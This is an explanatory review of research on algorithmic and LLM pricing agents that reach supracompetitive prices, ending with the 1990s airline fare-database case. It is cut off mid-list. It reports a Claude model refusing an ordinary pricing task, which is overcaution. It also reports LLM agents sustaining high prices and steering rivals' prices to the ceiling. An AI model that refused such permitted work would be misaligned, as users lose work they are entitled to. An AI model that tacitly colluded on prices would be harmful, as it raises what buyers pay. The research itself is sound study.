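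Some of this was visible in 2020, when Calvano and colleagues reported that in 92% of sessions every state led back to the long-run prices. They read this as programs restarting cooperation after a disruption. Their point about small cuts doesn't settle the matter, because prices can easily fall low on the way back to a single resting point. Still, the 17.5% gain should be read with caution, because finding the best plan requires a complete copy of the rival's table, which no real competitor would have. The gain shrank to 10.4% when the critics trained programs by the original stopping rule, and that figure comes from only five pairs.

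Studies also continue to find evidence of punishment. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports reward and punishment in every run it retained, with less variation than in the 2020 Q-learning results. But it tests the same kind of deviation, a one-off cut to the price that is best for that period, so it does not answer the critics' main objection. On current evidence, Q-learners probably deter crude price cuts but remain vulnerable to cleverer ones.

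If programs have merely stopped trying to undercut each other, a remedy that changes their opponents may lower prices more than one that hides past prices. When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from separate sessions, the price index fell from 0.67 to 0.13.

Chica and colleagues proved that prices can get stuck in this way, in a paper that first circulated in 2025. They give two conditions on the sellers' tables when exploration ends. In the states that matter from then on, the high price must have the highest entry. In the row where both sellers have just charged the high price, no other entry may exceed the value of charging that price for ever, which was 6.54 in the earlier example. If both conditions hold for every seller, they all charge the high price from then on, and the entries for undercutting never change again, even if they are very wrong.

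They also show that programs can reach this point from a table filled with zeros. If both sellers happen to draw the high price throughout the exploration phase, its entry grows while every other entry stays at zero. The lower bound on the probability of lock-in counts only this one path, so it does not show how often lock-in happens. With two sellers and 15 prices, the bound is at most 1 in 50,625. The same argument applies to the competitive price, and chance determines which of the two prices the programs lock in.

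This path also differs from the 2020 experiment, in which random exploration alone visited each entry about 20 times. Chica and colleagues acknowledge that after that many visits, the entries for undercutting reflect learned punishment more than ignorance. They show that some tables contain a real threat to return to the competitive price, while others lead a seller to charge the high price whatever its rival does. An observer who saw only the prices could not tell which kind of table a seller was using.

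### From simulation to a real market

Even if the punishments are real, the programs may take too long to learn them. Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, use Amazon's 15-minute price updates as a benchmark. On that schedule, the 850,000 periods that Calvano and colleagues' programs needed at mid-range settings would take about 24 years. Calvano and colleagues answer that profits start rising long before the programs settle, and that firms could train their software in a simulation first.

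Training beforehand is of limited help because programs learn to coordinate with a particular partner. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained programs with new partners and let them keep learning, the profit index fell from 85% to about 20%, then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Luo and colleagues estimate that recovery takes roughly 40,000 rounds, or about 14 months if prices update every 15 minutes.

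The results also depend on settings that the researcher chooses. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso held training at two million periods and gave the agents more prices to choose from, and the price index fell from 0.64 with 15 prices to 0.24 with 100. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 0.70 with 100 prices. The difference in measures explains only part of this gap, since a price index of 0.24 corresponds to a profit index of about 0.37 in the standard market. The rest probably comes from the different training schedules.

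Most of these simulations also pair identical programs with identical settings, which Luo and colleagues regard as a form of coordination before the game starts. They trained 1,000 programs in 500 sessions and sorted them by how well they colluded with their training partner and how well they performed against an opponent playing its best response. Each firm then chose a type of program and a learning rate instead of having them assigned. In the market, the programs played 10,000 rounds against opponents they had not trained with, which is about three months at the pace of price changes on Amazon.

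Collusion survived when both firms had a unit cost of 1. In one equilibrium (a pair of choices that neither firm would want to change), both firms picked collusive programs that adapt quickly, and the profit index was about 70%. In another, the firms mixed several types of program, and the index was about 50%.

However, the result was fragile. When one firm's cost fell to 0.8, that firm did best with a less collusive program that barely adapted, and collusion no longer persisted. Calvano and colleagues found a profit index of 76% with a much larger cost gap, but their two programs shared the same settings and had trained together. Luo and colleagues also found weaker collusion when horizons were shorter or when starting values were based on an uncooperative rival. Even when both firms had costs of 0.8, they used programs from the least collusive third in the equilibrium where both made the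 same single choice.

Programs that had trained together could exceed 80% on the profit index with little or no further adaptation. Luo and colleagues suggest that investigators could treat such instant coordination as a possible sign that firms had coordinated beforehand.

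## How algorithms reach high prices without seeing rivals

Hiding rivals' prices may not protect buyers, because several simple algorithms reach high prices with no information about rivals. These algorithms price high because they estimate demand incorrectly. The threat of punishment plays no part, since they cannot detect a rival's price cut. Hiding prices can still help with other algorithms. When Calvano and colleagues removed rivals' past prices from their programs' tables, most of the excess profit disappeared.

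### Price tests that fall into step

Many sellers set prices as if they had no competitors. *Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) cites an estimate that only 2.4% of sellers of Amazon's best-selling products ran algorithms that considered competitors' prices. A seller that ignores those prices tries various prices of its own, records its profit at each, and attributes every change in sales to its own price or to chance.

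Hansen and colleagues simulated a market in which a seller's sales equal 0.48 − 0.9 × its own price + 0.6 × its rival's price, and costs are zero. The competitive price is 0.40 and the monopoly price is 0.80. In an online appendix, they work out what a seller would conclude by fitting a line to its own past prices and sales.

If the two sellers' past prices moved independently, each seller correctly estimates its buyers' price sensitivity at 0.9. It counts the effect of the rival's average price as ordinary demand, but this does no harm, and both sellers end up charging 0.40. If their prices instead always rose and fell together, a seller that raised its price by 0.10 lost 0.09 units because of its own increase and gained 0.06 because of its rival's. It recorded a loss of only 0.03 units and concluded that buyers were a third as price-sensitive as they were. At that estimated sensitivity,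 the best price is 0.80, which is the monopoly price.

The effect is smaller when the rival's price only partly follows the seller's. The same reasoning gives a price of 0.53 if the rival's price typically moved half as much as the seller's own, and 0.73 if it moved nine-tenths as much.

This leaves open why programs that cannot see each other would test prices in step. Hansen and colleagues used UCB, the bandit learner that gives a bonus to rarely tried prices and chooses at random only to break ties. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) illustrates the effect with a market in which each of two sellers charges 0.50 or 2.00 and the cheaper one serves all the buyers. If both charge 2.00, they earn 1 each, and if both charge 0.50, they earn 0.625 each. If their prices differ, the cheaper seller earns 1.25 and the other earns nothing, so 0.50 is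 the better choice whatever the rival does.

UCB begins by trying each price once. If demand has no randomness, both sellers then hold identical records, whichever order they tried the prices in, so they make the same choice in every later period. From then on, each observes only two results, 1 at the high price and 0.625 at the low price of 0.50. UCB's exploration bonus occasionally leads both sellers to try the low price again, but they do so in the same period, so neither sees again what undercutting earns. Hansen and colleagues prove that the share of periods at the low price shrinks to zero.

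When demand is random, the sellers' records no longer match. In the larger simulations, with 91 possible prices, Hansen and colleagues varied the signal-to-noise ratio by adding a random shock to each period's profit. They ran each setting 500 times for two million periods.

| Signal-to-noise ratio | Largest shock to profit | Median price | Price index | Runs with both prices within one cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
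| 0.1 | ±10 | 0.47 | 0.18 | 3% |
| 0.4 | ±2.5 | 0.48 | 0.20 | 7% |
| 1 | ±1 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 25% |
| 10 | ±0.1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 69% |

A seller earns 0.144 per period at the competitive price and 0.192 at the monopoly price. Shocks several times larger than that still left prices well above the competitive level, so ordinary fluctuations in demand may not protect buyers. At a ratio of 10, each seller earned only 81% of what it could have against its rival's actual prices.

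Hansen and colleagues looked for the pattern in price records for 830 best-selling Amazon products. Across products, the correlations between the top two sellers' prices clustered near 0 and near 1. Those two sellers charged more relative to the others where demand seemed steadiest, judging by the flow of new reviews. This fits the theory, but shared cost changes could also make prices move together, and the researchers could not observe costs, demand or the sellers' software.

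### Why random tests may not be enough

Random price tests seem to prevent the high prices that matched tests may cause. In the same simulated market, Hansen and colleagues replaced UCB with a program that picks a random price 1% of the time and otherwise picks the price with the highest average profit. The median price fell to 0.41 or 0.42 at every noise level.

Banchio and Mantegazza show that random tests can also fail. They studied Q-learners with no memory of past prices, a fixed learning rate and a fixed chance of exploring. Suppose two such programs both charge 2.00 in the two-price market:

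1. Each occasionally tests 0.50 and earns 1.25, so its estimate for 0.50 creeps up until it passes the estimate for 2.00. One program switches to the low price.
2. The other now earns nothing at 2.00. Its estimate for that price drops quickly, and it switches too.
3. Both now earn 0.625. They use the low price in almost every period, so their estimates for it fall fast.
4. They rarely test 2.00, so their estimates for it hardly change and still reflect the time when both charged it. Soon 2.00 looks better again, and both go back up.

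Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. The programs explore independently, but each one's profit depends on both prices, so their estimates move together. This happens because a program learns quickly about the price it is using and slowly about the others.

More exploration would even out the learning, but the amount needed can be very large. Banchio and Mantegazza calculate it for a game in which two players each have $2 and decide whether to put it into a shared pool. The pool grows by a factor g, between 1 and 2, and the players split it equally. Keeping the money earns a player more whatever the other does. The coupled outcome disappears only if the exploration rate is at least 1 − √((2 − g)/g), which is 18% for g = 1.2 and 67% for g = 1.8. Researchers usually set the rate at 10% or less, and a shop that priced at random two-thirds of the time would lose a lot of money.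 The proof assumes that both players start with the same estimates, though simulations without that assumption gave similar average behaviour.

The 2024 proof that memoryless Q-learners approach the competitive outcome rests on different assumptions from this result, so the two need not conflict. In the proof, exploration becomes rare, while Banchio and Mantegazza hold it fixed and make each update very small. The contrast with Hansen and colleagues' random explorers is harder to explain, because any of several differences might matter. Those programs averaged all past profits instead of favouring recent ones, and they faced noisier profits and many more prices.

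### When sellers keep testing

*Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing* (Wu and Zeevi, 2026) models sellers that face noisy demand. *Oblivious* sellers estimate demand from their own prices alone, while *informed* sellers also use their rivals' prices. After each period, a seller updates its estimate, calculates the price that looks best and adds a small random amount to test demand. The outcome depends on how quickly those random amounts shrink.

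If oblivious sellers' price tests fade away, their average prices settle at one of a range of possible levels, depending on chance. In simulations where two sellers' tests faded at the same rate, most runs ended above the competitive price, some of them near the monopoly price. When one seller kept testing much more than the other, prices clustered around the competitive level. A seller that varies its price far more than its rival does estimates its buyers' price sensitivity accurately, because the rival's small price changes can explain little of the change in the seller's own sales.

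The seller that tests more responds correctly to the market, while its rival usually does not. Wu and Zeevi argue that each seller will therefore try to test more than the other, until neither lets its tests shrink over time. When the tests stay the same size, prices converge to the competitive level. The proof requires the tests to be strong relative to the sellers' influence on each other, but simulated prices converged in all 18 markets tried, even though none came close to meeting that condition.

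Permanent testing is expensive, and oblivious sellers earn less than the competitive profit. Informed sellers learn the true demand function and can test less and less over time. Wu and Zeevi conclude that every seller does better by using rivals' prices, and they regard high prices among oblivious sellers as failures to learn.

The conclusion depends on the escalation happening. When Wu and Zeevi compare the two strategies, they assume that oblivious sellers keep testing forever. This excludes a pair whose matched tests have faded and who now earn more than informed sellers would. Wu and Zeevi consider matched testing unlikely without explicit coordination, but two sellers who bought the same software and kept its default settings could easily run matched tests.

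Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner (2026), in *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition*, also found that prices depend on whether sellers use the same algorithm. They prove that a class of algorithms that includes Exp3 converges to competitive or nearly competitive prices. In their experiments, prices stayed high only when all sellers ran the same version of UCB or Q-learning. Mixing in a different algorithm soon made the market competitive, and UCB raised prices much less when there were more than three sellers.

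### Learning from prices never charged

A seller that can work out what other prices would have earned no longer has to wait until it happens to test a better one. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2023) isolate this effect in *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing*. If a seller charges $7, an *asynchronous* program updates only its estimate for $7, while a *synchronous* program, or full-information learner, updates its estimate for every price on its list.

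In the main experiment, two sellers offer identical products at a cost of 2, and buyers will pay up to 10. Neither program stores past prices or gives weight to future profit, so punishment cannot affect their pricing. Over 100 runs, the asynchronous programs ended at a median price of 8.34 and never below 5.06, after up to 4,600 periods. The synchronous programs all reached 2.13, one of the two competitive prices on the list, within about 105 periods.

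The asynchronous programs start with estimates higher than any possible profit, so they try one price after another as each earns less than estimated. They stop when both happen to charge the same price and it earns more than their estimates for any other. In one run they stopped at 8.89. Full updating, in which a program also calculates what the prices it didn't charge would have earned, prevents this. In the two-price market, a synchronous seller at 2.00 calculates that 0.50 would have earned 1.25, and cuts its price. Once both sellers charge 0.50, it calculates that 2.00 would earn nothing, so it stays at 0.50.

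Asynchronous programs are less likely to stop at the same high price when there are more sellers. The share of runs that ended above the competitive level fell from 100% with two sellers to 71.5% with three, 19.9% with four and 0.1% with ten. But in a version with differentiated products, the share was 61% with six sellers.

Some of the reduction in prices does not require seeing rivals' prices. Asker and colleagues told asynchronous programs that demand falls as price rises, so a seller that sold nothing at 8 could infer that it would have sold nothing at 9. This lowered prices far more than random experiments did.

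Even with full updating (synchronous learning), prices ended above the competitive level when programs remembered past prices and valued future profit, though they were lower than under asynchronous learning. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2021) object in *Algorithmic collusion, genuine and spurious* that the asynchronous programs explored mechanically because their starting estimates were inflated. They maintain that programs that explore at random learn real collusive strategies. The objection limits what the experiment shows about the 2020 Q-learners, but it does not refute the effect of full updating on sellers that cannot punish.

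Bichler and colleagues tested a wider range of programs in their 2026 round robin, pairing each of seven standard learners with itself and with every other. Each pair played ten runs of ten million periods in a market for identical products. Ten thousand periods were enough for two full-information learners, while pairs with one full-information learner took a median of 50,000 and bandit and reinforcement learners took a median of 600,000. At one price change every 15 minutes, 10,000 periods would last three and a half months and 600,000 about 17 years.

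Two copies of UCB never reached competitive prices, and their price index was 0.93, close to the price ceiling. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices. The exception, with an index of 0.46, paired PPO, a reinforcement learner that adjusts its pricing rule directly, with a full-information learner that forecasts its rival's price from recent ones. The round robin compares different algorithms, so the speeds may partly reflect other features of their design. Asker and colleagues' experiment gives cleaner evidence on the effect of information because it changes only the updating.

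A ban on seeing rivals' prices would not have helped against UCB, which learned only from its own profit even though every seller in the round robin could observe its rival's price. Such a ban could even slow competition by turning full-information learners into bandit learners and informed sellers into oblivious ones. But language models set lower prices when Bichler and colleagues hid rivals' prices from them. For simple learners, differences between the sellers' software, or independent tests that do not taper off, look more promising than hiding prices.

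### Whether to call it collusion

The economist Joseph Harrington, like Calvano and colleagues, reserves the word "collusion" for reward and punishment, and by that definition these sellers do not collude. But Banchio and Mantegazza call spontaneous coupling a form of collusion because an observer could not tell its results from those of sellers who punish each other under imperfect monitoring. In their cycle, one seller cuts its price, the other follows, and then both prices recover together, but the second seller cuts only because its own profit at the high price has collapsed.

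Bichler and colleagues avoid the word "collusion" in their work on language models because of its legal meaning. In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues question the standard intuition that high prices require either threats or a seller that fails to maximise its profit.

"Supracompetitive pricing" seems a better term than "collusion" here, because these programs do not model rivals and so cannot predict how they would react. The managers who choose the programs, however, may foresee the higher prices. Hansen and colleagues point out that firms could jointly gain from being "willfully misspecified", meaning that they adopt software that ignores competitors because they expect it to raise prices. Price records alone would not distinguish those firms from ones that simply bought a cheap pricing tool.

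## What LLM pricing agents do when they can and cannot see rivals' prices

The simple learning algorithms that reach high prices without seeing rivals' prices have no representation of a rival. An LLM pricing agent usually writes some reasoning before it sets a price, and much of that reasoning is about what the competitor charged and how the competitor might react. Researchers can hide the competitor's price and see how both the agent's price and its reasoning change.

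### One decision, step by step

Most experiments copy the agent that Fish and colleagues built. Its prompt contains a goal, the unit cost, the agent's own notes and a 100-period market record that includes the rival's prices. The agent keeps its notes in two files, one for plans and one for insights. In each period, the model writes its observations, new plans, new insights and a price. A program then reads the price, calculates sales from the demand formula and adds the result to the record.

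The model keeps no memory between calls, and each set of notes overwrites the last. Information older than 100 periods is lost unless the model copies it into its new notes. To test whether the notes matter, Fish and colleagues made GPT-4 the only seller in a market. It settled at the monopoly price in all 12 runs with its notes, but in only 6 of 12 when they erased both note files after every period. Erasing just one file made almost no difference.

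They also used the single-seller market to choose a model. Of five models available in late 2023, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price, and it did so in all three of its runs. Claude 2.1 refused the task in two of its three runs, once on the grounds that pricing advice might take advantage of consumers.

The market in the two-seller experiments is about as transparent as possible, because each agent learns its rival's exact price with a one-period delay.

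### Two prompts, two price levels

The main experiment ran GPT-4 agents in the standard test market 21 times with each of two prompts, for 300 periods per run. Both prompts tell the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. The *profit prompt* ends with a warning against actions that undermine profitability. The *undercutting prompt* ends by allowing risky or aggressive tests and noting that pricing below the competitor usually increases sales. Neither prompt mentions retaliation, price wars or cooperation.

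Over the last 50 periods, both prompts produced prices above the competitive benchmark. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was 1.69, a price index of about 0.48. With the profit prompt, prices were much higher, sometimes above the monopoly price, and total profits came close to the monopoly level.

The undercutting prompt seems to have changed what the agents emphasised rather than given them new information. Fish and colleagues asked fresh agents, 20 with each prompt, whether charging less than a competitor typically leads to more sales, and all 40 said yes. When a seller with the undercutting prompt faced one with the profit prompt, prices stayed above the competitive level, but the seller with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more. A firm therefore has some reason to avoid the profit prompt unless it expects its rival to use it too.

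The result also held under small random changes in demand. This is weak evidence about secret price cuts, however, because the agents could still see each other's prices and did not have to guess why their sales had fallen.

In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the profit prompt. The average price was 1.79, a price index of 0.70, but the profit index was only about 0.43. If both sellers had held their price at 1.79, the profit index would have been 0.89, so the average must include runs in which prices were too high or too uneven to yield high profits.

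### Planted notes about price wars

The agents' plans from the main experiment contain 88,419 sentences. Only 239 mention a price war, and 221 of those are closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. Agents with the profit prompt wrote about 60% of the 221, which is consistent with their higher prices, though the prompt could have caused both the sentences and the prices.

To test whether an agent's notes affect its prices, Fish and colleagues reset a finished run to an early period (2 to 13) and replaced one agent's notes with a single sentence, such as advice to avoid drastic price drops. They then let the agent choose its price again and compared it with the original. Three sentences, 42 runs, two agents and 12 periods gave 3,024 comparisons. The planted sentences raised the price by 0.039 on average, or about 0.09 on the price index. The rise was 0.058 with the undercutting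 prompt and 0.020 with the profit prompt, perhaps because agents with the profit prompt were already avoiding price cuts.

A second test makes it unlikely that the erasure alone moved prices. After the same erasure, four planted sentences in favour of undercutting *lowered* the price by 0.038, so the notes do affect the price. The test covers only one decision at a time, early in a run, and does not show how much of the final price level comes from concern about price wars.

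### Does the agent punish a price cut?

Fish and colleagues fitted a regression to periods 101 to 300 to find out how agents responded to each other. The regression predicts an agent's price from its own price and its rival's price in the previous period.

| Prompt for both agents | Weight on own last price | Weight on rival's last price |
|---|---|---|
| Profit prompt | 0.484 | 0.103 |
| Undercutting prompt | 0.280 | 0.022 |

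With the profit prompt, an agent whose rival had charged 10 cents less tended to charge about 1 cent less. This reduction then shrank by about half each period. Fish and colleagues interpret this as reward and punishment that fade over several periods, and note that the pattern is stronger with the prompt that led to higher prices.

The evidence for punishment seems weak. As the rival's price falls from 1.92 to 1.47 in this market, a seller's best one-off reply falls from 1.66 to 1.47, or about 4 cents for every 10. A seller that was not trying to punish its rival would therefore also lower its price, and by more than these agents did. Q-learners responded far more sharply when Calvano and colleagues forced a rival to cut its price. The regression also relies on whatever price changes happened to occur, and with the undercutting prompt the weight on the rival's price is barely distinguishable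 from zero.

The planted notes are better evidence that visible prices matter, because an agent that expects its rival to notice a price cut and respond has a reason not to make one. But the agents could see each other's prices in all of these runs, so testing the effect of visibility requires runs in which they cannot.

### Hiding the rival's price

Bichler and colleagues did this in the same market with Gemini 3 Flash. Their control agent follows the design above, with the profit prompt and a single file of notes. They changed one feature of it at a time and ran each version five times.

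In some versions, a summary replaced the period-by-period record. It had one row for each price the agent had charged, with average sales, average profit, how much profit varied, and its recent trend. If rivals' prices were visible, the row also gave the rival's average price in the periods when the agent charged that price. The table shows average prices over the last third of each run. Buyers' surplus, the gap between what the product was worth to buyers and what they paid, would be 71.5 per period at the competitive price and 32.7 at the monopoly price.

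| What both agents received | Average price | Price index | Buyers' surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full record with rival's prices (control) | 1.91 | 0.97 | 33.7 |
| Full record without rival's prices | 1.73 | 0.56 | 49.6 |
| Summary with rival's average prices | 1.71 | 0.53 | 50.7 |
| Summary without rival's prices | 1.61 | 0.31 | 59.2 |
| Same, with probabilities over a list of prices, revised every 50 periods | 1.53 | 0.13 | 66.1 |

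Hiding the rival's price and summarising the record each cut the index by nearly half, and doing both lowered it further. The summary had the more consistent effect. Every run with the summary ended below every control run, but the runs with hidden prices ranged from about 0.25 to 0.93, overlapping slightly with the control runs, which ranged from 0.92 to 1.01. Hiding the rival's price therefore made high prices less consistent but did not rule them out.

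Changing only the form of the answer had no such effect. Agents that chose from a list of 21 prices ended at 1.95, and agents that returned probabilities over that list ended at 1.94, both slightly above the monopoly price. The setup in the last row of the table differs in several ways at once, including the length of the history and the number of periods, so its result can't be attributed to any one of them.

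Bichler and colleagues write at one point that rival-price *visibility* seems to make coordination harder. This looks like a slip, because the agents they were describing set low prices without seeing rivals' prices, and the tests in the table support the opposite conclusion.

A summary probably works about as well as hiding the price partly because it removes the order of events. From a full record, an agent can see that it cut its price in one period and its rival followed in the next. From the summary, it learns what each of its own prices earned on average, which helps it find a profitable price but is nearly useless for spotting retaliation. A shorter record did not have the same effect. Agents that chose from the list and saw only the last five periods, in order and with rivals' prices, still ended above the monopoly price.

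The agents' notes changed in the same direction as their prices. Bichler and colleagues counted phrases about topics such as the rival's reactions, price wars and undercutting. At least one such phrase appeared in 98% of the control agents' notes, compared with 82% when agents were given the summary and 45% when prices were hidden. When agents had the summary, hidden prices and a list of prices to choose from, the share was 6%, and the agents wrote mostly about which prices had sold well. The notes may not accurately reflect how a model reaches its price.

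None of these runs had random demand, so some agents in the hidden-price runs may have inferred a rival's price cut from their own lost sales. If random changes in demand had masked those losses, hiding prices might have had a larger effect.

### Identical products

In the market with identical products, the contrast was larger. Cost was 0.10 and the price ceiling was 0.36. Two agents that saw the full record and each other's prices sold at 0.32 on average and captured 85% of the surplus that buyers and sellers could share. Two agents that saw summaries and no rival prices sold at 0.113 and captured 5%. Bichler and colleagues did not separate the effects of visibility and summaries in this market, so the results of the five-run tests may not hold exactly here.

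The summary agents behaved much like a simple search program written by Bichler and colleagues. The program has no information about its rival. It puts more than half its weight on its own recent prices, otherwise favours prices that have recently earned well, and penalises any price above the one it has used most. When it replaced the language model in 70 simulated markets, its final average price differed from the model's by only 0.020 on average. Against four standard learning algorithms, the language model with summaries earned about 71% of all profits over 2,000 periods, mostly by undercutting algorithms that were still exploring.

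In one run, the agent with the full record used its rival's visible price quite differently. The rival followed a rule that raised its price one step after a period with a sale and lowered it one step after a period without one. From the third period on, the agent charged exactly the same price as the rival. Each tie split the customers, so the rival made a sale and raised its price again. Both prices reached the ceiling in period 21 and stayed there.

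Transparency can also lower prices when an opposing algorithm uses the visible prices to take customers from the LLM agent. In one 300-period run, a full-information learner earned 71% of the profits. It priced just below the agent until the agent gave up its high price and both fell to about 0.19. In the standard test market, the agent's average price index was 0.04 against another full-information learner and 0.36 against Exp3, a bandit learner.

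### When only one seller can see

Real competitors rarely buy the same data. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that had the full record with one that had summaries and returned probabilities, again with identical products. They ran the pair once with both agents seeing their rival's price and once with only the full-record agent seeing it.

With both prices visible, the first agent settled at the ceiling of 0.36. The summary agent matched it two-thirds of the time and otherwise priced one step lower, winning every customer when it did. Buyers paid 0.356 on average. With the price hidden, the summary agent could not set its price exactly one step below the first agent's, but it could still tell from its own sales whether its rival had charged more (it sold to everyone), less (it sold to nobody) or the same (it sold to half). It followed the first agent's price upward from below, and the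 first agent occasionally cut its price to win customers back. The average price was 0.26, still far above the cost of 0.10.

The less informed agent earned more than its rival in both runs, taking 66% of the profits when it saw the price and 71% when it did not. The better-informed agent kept its own price high, which let the other undercut it.

Prices were also higher in two similar comparisons when rivals' prices were visible. When the second agent had summaries but named a single price, the average was 0.28 with visible prices and 0.25 without. When two of the probability agents were in the market, the averages were 0.118 and 0.112, respectively. Each of these results comes from a single run of an agent whose choices are partly random, so the smaller gaps may be due to chance.

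Keppo and colleagues tested unequal access to rivals' prices with more repetition, using DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a smaller open model, in the standard test market. Each prompt stated a discount factor of 0.95. A run ended once the two prices had stayed within 5% of each other for 100 periods, or after 1,000 periods. Over ten runs, agents that saw each other's past prices settled at an average price of 1.80, a price index of 0.73. When only one agent saw the other's prices, the average was 1.58, an index of 0.23.

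For example, in one run the agent without rival data settled at 1.60 and held that price. The informed agent tried 1.65 early on, saw that the other did not follow, and later tested 1.55. It kept the lower price after noting that its competitor's price never moved. By the demand formula, the cut from 1.60 to 1.55 reduced the uninformed agent's share of customers from about 45% to 41%. Because demand was fixed, this loss reliably indicated a price cut, but the uninformed agent did not respond. This fits Keppo and colleagues' theory of detection and punishment.

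Keppo and colleagues did not test two agents that both lacked data, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of less information from that of unequal information. The theory suggests that sellers would compete at least as hard when both are blind as when only one is, since neither could punish the other. But if unequal data is what prevents collusion, two equally blind sellers might earn more together. Bichler and colleagues blinded both sellers and got an index of 0.56, higher than Keppo and colleagues' 0.23. However, they used a different model and prompt, and their control index was also higher, so the comparison does not show which explanation is right.

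In a check with GPT-5-mini, with five runs for each version, hiding data from one seller lowered the price from 2.31 to 2.09, or from 57% to 42% above the competitive benchmark. Both prices exceed the monopoly price of 1.92. If both sellers charged 2.31, each would earn 0.24 per period, barely more than the 0.22 they would earn at the competitive price. At 2.09, each would earn 0.32. Hiding the data therefore probably helped buyers a little and the sellers a lot.

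GPT-5-mini may simply misjudge this market. When prompted to consider only the current period, both agents charged about 1.05, barely above cost. When Keppo and colleagues instead instructed patient agents to avoid collusion, prices also fell to about 1.04 among agents with equal data, but agents with unequal data charged more, at 1.44.

### More sellers and different models

When sellers can't see each other's prices, adding more sellers makes a price cut by any one of them harder to detect from lost sales. Keppo and colleagues ran markets of two to five patient agents and compared prices in all of them with 1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. Prices were 22% above that benchmark with two sellers, 36% with three, 11% with four and 3% with five, and they conclude that collusion breaks down as the market grows.

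But when sellers join the market, the competitive price falls, and the monopoly price rises because buyers have more products to choose from. The table shows both benchmarks, recalculated from the demand formula.

| Sellers | Price reached | Competitive price | Monopoly price | Price index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.47 | 1.92 | 0.73 |
| 3 | 2.00 | 1.37 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.63 | 1.33 | 2.05 | 0.42 |
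| 5 | 1.51 | 1.31 | 2.10 | 0.26 |

Prices fall with four or more sellers, but the apparent collapse to near-competitive levels comes mostly from the choice of benchmark. With the right benchmark, five sellers still charged about 15% above the competitive price. That figure understates the markup, because their prices never settled and it uses the lowest price in the final period. Agreement also takes longer with more sellers, averaging 542 periods for four sellers compared with 195 for two. The three-seller result may be partly luck, since the monopoly price in that market is 2.00, a round number that several agents could easily pick.

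In Bichler and colleagues' single runs with identical products, three agents with full records and visible prices charged 0.26 on average, while four held the ceiling of 0.36 from period 74 onward. Here too, prices did not decline steadily as the number of agents increased. In markets of three that mixed these agents with probability agents, prices fell almost to cost.

When Keppo and colleagues paired the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version, the price still reached 1.78, although it took more than twice as long. In one run, the larger model held a steady price early on and the smaller one gradually learned to follow it. When they paired the language model with a trained Q-learner, prices never settled, and the lower of the two prices ended only 2% above the competitive price, or 8% if the Q-learner kept learning. The Q-learner often jumped to a new price in response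 to the last pair of prices, and the language model's attempts to hold a steady price had no visible effect on it.

Telling agents how much to value future profit had mixed effects on their prices. Keppo and colleagues' DeepSeek agents charged the competitive price of 1.47 when both agents' prompts set the discount factor to zero, and 1.62 on average when only one did. Fish and colleagues used ordinary words instead, rewriting the undercutting prompt to say that profit now is better than profit later, but GPT-4's average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. Its plans mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, possibly because the new sentence drew attention to the future.

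A change of model can also remove most of the effect. In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) repeated the GPT-4 experiment with DeepSeek-V3.1, a cheaper model, before testing ways to bring prices down. The test used the same prompts, 100-period record and number of runs. The profit prompt again led to higher prices than the undercutting prompt, but only 76% of runs with the profit prompt ended above the competitive price, and about 5% ended above the monopoly price. With the undercutting prompt, the average price was below the competitive price.

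Garra also found that the two sellers' average prices were close to each other in most runs, whether high or low. These agents could see each other's prices and apparently followed them, yet many pairs ended up near the competitive price.

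## Announcements and messages between sellers

Past prices let a seller notice a rival's price cut, but they do not settle which higher price the sellers should move to, or when. An announcement of a future price can settle both.

A seller can also propose a higher price by charging it, but it loses profit if its rival doesn't follow. Suppose both sellers in the standard test market charge the competitive price of 1.47, and one raises its price to 1.92. Its profit falls from 0.223 per period to about 0.12, while its rival's rises to about 0.37. The rival would earn only 0.337 if it also charged 1.92, so it has a reason to wait.

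A seller can avoid this loss by announcing a price increase that it can withdraw before any buyer acts on it. If the rival announces the same increase, both go ahead. Otherwise the seller cancels the increase and has lost no customers. Economists call such messages cheap talk. Because these messages aren't binding, a seller can agree to 1.92 and then charge 1.66, so the others also need to see its actual price.

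Fast pricing software probably narrows the difference between announcing a price and charging it. A seller that can reprice every 15 minutes can try 1.92 for one interval and return to its old price if no one follows, losing a few sales.

### The airline fare database

In December 1992 the US government sued eight airlines, including American, Delta and United, over their use of a shared fare database. The Airline Tariff Publishing Company (ATP), owned by a group of airlines, collected fare changes from nearly every domestic carrier at least once each workday and passed them on to the other airlines and to the reservation systems that travel agents used. The airlines settled without a trial or any admission, so the fullest account is the government's own, in the Department of Justice's *United States v. Airline Tariff Publishing Company* (1994).

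An airline could give a fare a *first ticket date*, when sales would begin, and a *last ticket date*, when they would end. It could also attach a footnote code, such as "A" or "32", and use the same code on several routes to show that it wanted them treated as a package. None of this was binding, since the airline could change the dates or withdraw the fare at will.

An airline proposed an increase by filing higher fares with a future start date. A competitor accepted by filing the same fares with the same date, or made a counterproposal by filing different ones. If some carriers held out, the others postponed the date, often for several weeks. A Continental employee said they could delay an increase "again and again until we have the full cooperation" of the other carriers.

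The government identified more than fifty such agreements from the period between April 1988 and May 1990, covering hundreds of routes. One affected 400 routes, and an economist working for the government estimated that it cost travellers at least $11 million on just 29 of them.

Airlines used the same tools to get rid of discounts. In April 1989 American offered low fares on a few flights a day between Dallas and Chicago, and Delta responded by offering them on all its flights there. American then made three filings:

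1. It matched Delta on all its own Dallas–Chicago flights, but with an end date only a few days away.
2. It filed the arrangement it preferred, with discounts on two flights only, to start at a future date.
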